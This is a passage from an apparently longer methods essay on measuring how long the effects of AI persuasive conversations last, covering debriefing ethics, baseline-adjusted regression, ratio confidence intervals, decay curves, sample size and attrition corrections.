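The best compromise is to use only accurate claims about issues on which reasonable people disagree. Researchers then have no false claims to correct, and they can tell participants at once that the conversation was one-sided and save the details for later. Sheen chose kidney markets partly because around 80% of economists support them, compared with 44% of the public, and thought it more ethical to move people towards the experts' view. The economists' support doesn't settle whether selling kidneys is right. An experiment limited to accurate claims can't show how long people go on believing lies. Selected facts can also mislead, and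 participants who know the model was one-sided may discount its claims.

Researchers can also ask for consent in advance by telling everyone, including the control group, that some conversations may be one-sided and that they will get a full explanation by a certain date. This warning may make people more suspicious and harder to persuade. It doesn't obviously favour one kind of message, though people watching for manipulation might notice an emotional appeal more easily than a slanted statistic.

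Assigning people to different delays also reduces the ethical problem, because each person can get the explanation right after their only follow-up. With equal groups at 1, 7, 30 and 90 days, the average wait is 32 days, compared with 90 for a panel that answers every survey. People who don't respond should get the explanation on the day their survey closes, through the service that recruited them. Some won't open it, and researchers can't require them to take a quiz.

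A randomly chosen group could get the full explanation immediately and still take the three-month survey. This would show whether the correction lasts, but it would require more participants.

None of this is enough for some topics. A study shouldn't leave people with false beliefs about a medicine they might take or an election they are about to vote in. Researchers should correct those beliefs in the same session, which means the evaluation can't measure how long they would have lasted uncorrected. For less dangerous falsehoods, an ethics board might accept a one-day delay before the correction. To estimate the effect at three months, researchers would then have to assume that belief in false claims fades as belief in true ones does, which the experiment couldn't test.

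## How to estimate and compare decay

Researchers can estimate each conversation's effect at each delay by comparing the people who had it with control participants who answered at the same time, since opinions may have shifted in both groups by then.

### Adjusting for where people started

Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but in any single experiment they differ a little by chance. Suppose that people in the emotional group start at 46 on a 100-point scale of opposition to wolves, while the control group starts at 50. Suppose also that the conversation has no effect. A chance gap usually shrinks, because some people were in an unusual mood when they first answered, so three months later the emotional group might be at 47 and the control group still at 50. Researchers commonly calculate the effect in one of three ways:

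| Method | Calculation | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compare later attitudes | 47 − 50 | −3 |
| Compare changes | (47 − 46) − (50 − 50) | +1 |
| Adjust for the initial attitude | (47 − 50) − 0.75 × (46 − 50) | 0 |

Only the adjusted calculation gives the right answer, because it allows for three-quarters of the initial gap to remain. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* uses a trial of acupuncture to explain the two errors, which go in opposite directions. Researchers don't have to guess the 0.75, since they can estimate it from the data with a regression:

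**later attitude = constant + effect × group + b × initial attitude**

Here "group" is 1 for people who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for the control group. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* treats the other two methods as special cases of this regression, with b fixed at 0 or 1. According to *Bias, precision and statistical power of analysis of covariance*, the general consensus favours adjusting for important baseline characteristics, however carefully researchers formed the groups.

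The same regression can be used at every delay, with the follow-up answers in place of the immediate ones. For their follow-up after five to ten months, Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the immediate effect using only conversations whose participants had answered the later survey. Otherwise, a change in who answered could have caused part of the apparent decay.

### Why before-and-after change misleads

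A simpler analysis that follows only the persuaded group and treats any change since the start as the effect can go wrong, as data from Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) show. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a 9-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. Forty-seven people rated the acts again two weeks later.

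| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Extra fall with the persuasive chatbot | | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The effect is the same at both times after subtracting the change in the neutral conversations, although Teng and colleagues describe it as growing over the two weeks. The ratings in the first row continued to fall during that time, but the ratings after neutral conversations fell by the same amount.

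Even this subtraction may not be enough. The chatbot argued for leniency only when someone's first rating was above the midpoint, so some unusually high ratings would probably have fallen anyway. The experiment by Moore and colleagues has the same risk. The acts in the neutral conversations started much closer to the midpoint on average, so their ratings were less likely to drop. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

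Researchers also shouldn't test each group's change separately and then compare which changes are significant, a problem that came up with Sheen's results on kidney markets. Suppose emotional and analytic conversations cause exactly the same change, and each group has a 50% chance of showing a significant result. Half the time, one group's change will be significant and the other's won't. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, show that this procedure can produce false differences up to 50% of the time with two groups and 75% with three. Testing the difference between the groups directly keeps the rate at the intended 5%.

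### An interval for the retained share

The retained share divides one uncertain number by another, so researchers have to allow for error in both. Fieller's method, the classic solution, does this by testing every possible share. If the true share is r, then the remaining effect minus r times the immediate effect should be zero, apart from chance. The 95% interval consists of every value of r that satisfies:

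**|remaining effect − r × immediate effect| ≤ 1.96 × standard error of that difference**

Suppose the immediate effect is 10 points and the remaining effect is 5, each with a standard error of 1 and no correlation between their errors. To test whether 25% of the immediate effect remains, we subtract 2.5 from 5 and get 2.5. The standard error of this difference is √(1 + 0.25²), or 1.03, so the difference is 2.4 standard errors from zero and we reject 25%. For 40%, the difference is 1 point, which is less than one standard error from zero, so 40% stays in the confidence interval.

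The next table keeps the standard errors at 1 and the estimated share at 50%, but makes the effects smaller:

| Immediate effect | Remaining effect | Retained share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 30% to 74% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 50% | −16% to 191% |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 50% | Any value at all |

If the immediate effect is 1.5 points with a standard error of 1, the true effect could easily be zero, so we can't say what share of it remains. Von Luxburg and Franz (2007) explain why with a drawing in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*. The horizontal axis shows the immediate effect, and the vertical axis shows the remaining effect. A line runs from the origin to the point for the two estimates, and its slope is the retained share. An ellipse around the point represents the uncertainty, and the lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse give the limits of the interval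 for that share. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, where the immediate effect is zero, the possible lines include a vertical one, which has an infinite slope.

The bootstrap is another way to calculate the interval. A computer randomly draws a new sample from the original participants with replacement, so some people appear several times and others not at all, then recalculates both effects and their ratio. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. If people answered at both times, the computer has to keep each person's two answers together, because the errors in those answers are related.

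Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, recommends this ordinary bootstrap only if the standard error of the denominator, here the immediate effect, is less than a third of that effect. With weaker effects, it can produce an interval that is much too narrow. Fieller's method still works in those cases, as does a bootstrap that resamples Fieller's test instead of the ratio. Franz also warns against reporting a ratio only when its interval has finite limits, since this selection makes the stated 95% confidence level unreliable.

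Averaging each person's retained share can be misleading because a few people who barely moved at first can dominate the result. Someone who moves 1 point on the first day and is 6 points from her starting position a month later has a retained share of 600%. In Franz's simulations, averages of individual ratios were often biased, and larger samples could make their intervals less accurate.

When little of an effect remains, the estimate of the share that persists can be imprecise even if the immediate effect was large. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), 1,104 Democrats talked for five minutes with a chatbot that either represented a typical Republican or debated whether cats or dogs are better. Right after the conversation, people who had talked with the "Republican" felt 9.75 points warmer towards Republicans than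 the control group did, on a 100-point scale. A week later, the difference was 1.03 points (interval −0.41 to 2.47), or 11% of the immediate effect. Fieller's method gives an interval of about −4% to 26% for this share, if we ignore the correlation between the two estimates.

The share of the effect that remains also depends on the scale. Many of the Democrats gave ratings at or near zero a week later, which the planned analysis doesn't handle well. When Lira Luttges and colleagues replaced the ratings with ranks, 21% of the effect remained, and the remaining effect became statistically significant. Both analyses are reasonable, so researchers should choose the main one before they see the results.

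Reports should give both the remaining effect and the retained share, each with its interval, because two messages can be equal on one measure and differ widely on the other, as A and B did in the first example.

### What one follow-up says about the curve

Suppose that 40% of an effect remains after 30 days, which is close to the one-month results for GPT-4o. It is tempting to turn this into a half-life, the time an effect takes to lose half its size. This assumes *exponential decay*, in which the effect loses the same proportion every day:

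**retained share = e^(−kt)**

Here t is the delay in days. If 40% of the initial change remains at 30 days, k is about 0.031 and the half-life is about 23 days. After 300 days, the remaining share would be 0.4 to the tenth power, or about 0.01%.

Under a *power curve*, the effect fades quickly at first and then more and more slowly:

**retained share = (1 + t)^(−b)**

The same 40% gives a b of about 0.27 and a predicted share of 22% after 300 days. This curve has no fixed half-life. The effect takes about 12 days to fall to half its initial size and another 167 days to fall to a quarter.

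Perhaps part of the effect never fades, for instance because some people adopt a new opinion for good. The last column of this table assumes that 14% of the effect is permanent and the rest decays exponentially:

| Delay | Exponential | Power curve | Exponential with 14% permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 97% | 83% | 97% |
| 7 days | 81% | 57% | 79% |
| 30 days | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 90 days | 6% | 30% | 16% |
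| 300 days | 0.01% | 22% | 14% |

All three curves pass through 40% at 30 days, so a single follow-up gives no reason to prefer one of them. Researchers with only one follow-up therefore shouldn't report a half-life, because their data would equally support a prediction that 22% will be left after 300 days.

The later study of AI persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% of the effect remained at a median of ten months, or about 300 days. This is far more than simple exponential decay predicts, and the uncertainty around the 14% is wide enough to include the power curve's 22%. Effects may therefore fade more slowly after the first month, but the evidence is only suggestive because the 40% and the 14% come from different experiments. The ten-month result combines newer models with GPT-4o, and champion debaters chose its ten issues as the ones they expected to argue most persuasively.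 Some people also answered after only five months.

Even a perfect fit to the power curve would not show that any individual's opinion follows it. If each person's effect decays exponentially, but some people lose it within days and others over years, the average will fall steeply and then level off.

In the proposed evaluation, the seven-day and 90-day surveys should best distinguish these curves. Researchers can fit each curve to the data from all but one delay and check which best predicts the result at the omitted delay. If no curve predicts it reliably, they should compare the emotional and analytic conversations at each delay, because a single half-life for each could hide that one had the larger effect after a week and the other after three months.

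### How many people the comparison needs

Testing whether a conversation works on the day takes far fewer people than testing which of two conversations has the larger effect later. For a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed in each arm is roughly:

**2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²**

Assume a residual standard deviation of 20 points, meaning the variation in attitudes left after adjusting for where people started. The other figures are also assumptions, chosen for illustration:

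| Comparison | Difference to detect | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded group and control group, immediately | 10 points | 63 |
| Emotional and analytic groups at follow-up, with remaining effects of 4 and 2 | 2 points | 1,570 |

The difference is a fifth as large, so detecting it takes 25 times as many people. If 30% drop out before the follow-up, researchers have to recruit about 2,240 per arm to end up with 1,570. Recruiting for all four arms at one delay would then take nearly 9,000 people.

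This sample size is already much smaller because it assumes adjustment for the initial attitude. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 30 points and later attitudes correlate 0.75 with earlier ones, the adjustment reduces the standard deviation to about 20 points. Without it, the same comparison would need about 3,530 people per arm.

Comparing the retained shares takes slightly more people, because the immediate effects are uncertain too. If both immediate effects are 10 points and the remaining effects are 4 and 2 points, the retained shares are 40% and 20%. Detecting this difference takes about 1,760 people per arm at each of the two times, if different people answer each time. Few projects can recruit that many for all five times. Most participants should therefore be assigned to the immediate measurement and the delay that matters most, with smaller groups in between to show the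 shape of the curve.

### When some people don't come back

A larger sample doesn't help if the people who return for the follow-up differ from those who don't. Suppose that 40 of the 100 people in the emotional group follow farming news. After three months, these 40 are still 10 points more opposed to wolves, while the other 60 have gone back to their old opinions. The true remaining effect, averaged over the whole group, is 4 points.

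All 40 of the people who follow farming news answer the last survey, but only 30 of the other 60 do. The average effect among those 70 people is 400 / 70, or 5.7 points, so attrition has inflated the effect by more than 40%. In the control group, 70% of each kind of person return. The treatment and control groups therefore have the same overall return rate, and a researcher who compared only those rates would miss the problem.

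*Reweighting* can correct this estimate if the first survey asked whether people follow farming news. The 40 who follow it count once. The 30 others count twice, because only half of their group came back and each also stands in for someone who didn't. The average is then 400 / 100, or 4 points, which is correct. In practice, researchers estimate each person's chance of returning from several characteristics and weight each person who returns by one divided by that chance.

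Reweighting assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics and the same conversation have the same later attitudes on average, whether or not they answer the follow-up survey. It fails if the conversation makes some people care about wolves and they answer for that reason, unless the researchers recorded something that reflects this. It also fails if nobody of a certain kind answers, because there is no one to give extra weight to.

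*Lee bounds*, named after the economist David Lee (not the Lee of the tuition experiment), are more cautious. They give a range for the effect on people who would answer the survey whichever group they were in, rather than a corrected estimate. Suppose that 80% of the emotional group returns, compared with 70% of the control group. If the conversation can only make people more likely to return, then 10 of every 80 people who came back did so because of it. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) explains that the difference in attrition rates shows how many such people there are. It doesn't show who they are, so researchers drop the 10 highest of every 80 answers to get the lower bound, and the 10 lowest instead to get the upper bound.

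This method doesn't require knowing why people left, but it makes two assumptions, which *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) sets out. Researchers must have assigned people to groups at random, and the conversation must affect everyone's willingness to return in the same direction, if at all. The second assumption, called *monotonicity*, would be false if a harrowing story made some people more willing to answer another survey and others less willing. It is also false in the farming example, where the conversation made people who follow the news more likely to return and everyone else less likely. Since the return rates were equal, the method would drop nobody and leave the wrong answer of 5.7 unchanged.

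Okamoto (2023) notes in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* that whether monotonicity holds is sometimes unclear, and that many researchers find the bounds too wide to be informative. If answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, dropping the 10 highest or 10 lowest of every 80 moves the average by about 4.7 points. An estimated effect of 4 points would become a range from −0.7 to 8.7, before allowing for sampling error. Keeping return rates similar, for example by paying more for the last survey, therefore helps more than any later correction.

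Reweighting and bounds are both useful checks. In their follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders held under both. In the earlier study, they assumed that people who left before giving their final rating still held their initial attitude. This is a sensible test of whether a result depends on dropouts, though it will understate the effect if the conversation persuaded some of them.

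### A rule to fix in advance

Researchers who measure attitudes at four delays, on several scales and with several corrections for attrition, can usually find some analysis in which one kind of message did better. With four independent tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is almost one in five. Researchers should therefore publish their main delay, attitude measure, regression and threshold for a meaningful difference before collecting data.

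For an evaluation with its main follow-up at three months, a suitable rule would let researchers conclude that emotional persuasion lasts longer than analytic persuasion only if:

- both immediate effects are at least three times their standard errors, so that the retained shares mean something;
- the emotional conversation's retained share is higher, and the 95% interval for the difference between the shares excludes zero;
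- its remaining effect is also larger, and the 95% interval for that difference excludes zero; and
- both differences still exclude zero after reweighting for attrition.

The same conditions apply in reverse to analytic persuasion. If only the share or only the remaining effect is higher, researchers should report just that, without claiming that one kind of persuasion lasts longer. They should publish Lee bounds for the differences and, if the bounds include zero, say that the conclusion depends on the assumptions behind the reweighting. Repeating the analysis while leaving out one issue at a time can show whether a single issue produced the whole result.

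If the intervals include zero, the experiment hasn't shown that the two kinds of persuasion last equally long, because the intervals may also include a large difference. In the 400-person experiment in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a dialogue with an AI raised intellectual humility by 0.187 points, and the effect was still 0.187 two weeks later, "without detectable decay". But the 95% interval for the change in the effect runs from −0.092 to 0.091, so the effect could have shrunk by nearly half.

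To show equivalence, researchers have to decide in advance how small a difference would be too small to matter, then show that the real difference is smaller. Suppose they choose 2 points for the remaining effects and 20 percentage points for the retained shares. They can call the two kinds of persuasion equivalent if the 90% interval for each difference lies entirely within these limits. (Equivalence tests usually use 90% intervals because they test each limit separately at the 5% level.)

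With 1,570 people per arm and a standard deviation of 20, an observed difference of 0.3 points between the remaining effects would have an interval from about −0.9 to 1.5, which is inside the limits. With 200 people per arm, the interval would run from −3.0 to 3.6, and the result would be inconclusive. If the remaining effects are truly equal, researchers need about 1,710 people per arm at follow-up to have an 80% chance of showing that the difference is within the limits, which means recruiting about 2,450 per arm.

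The rule should also require both remaining effects to be clearly above zero. Otherwise, two conversations whose effects have disappeared by the third month will easily pass an equivalence test, even if one effect took ten weeks to fade and the other was gone the next morning.
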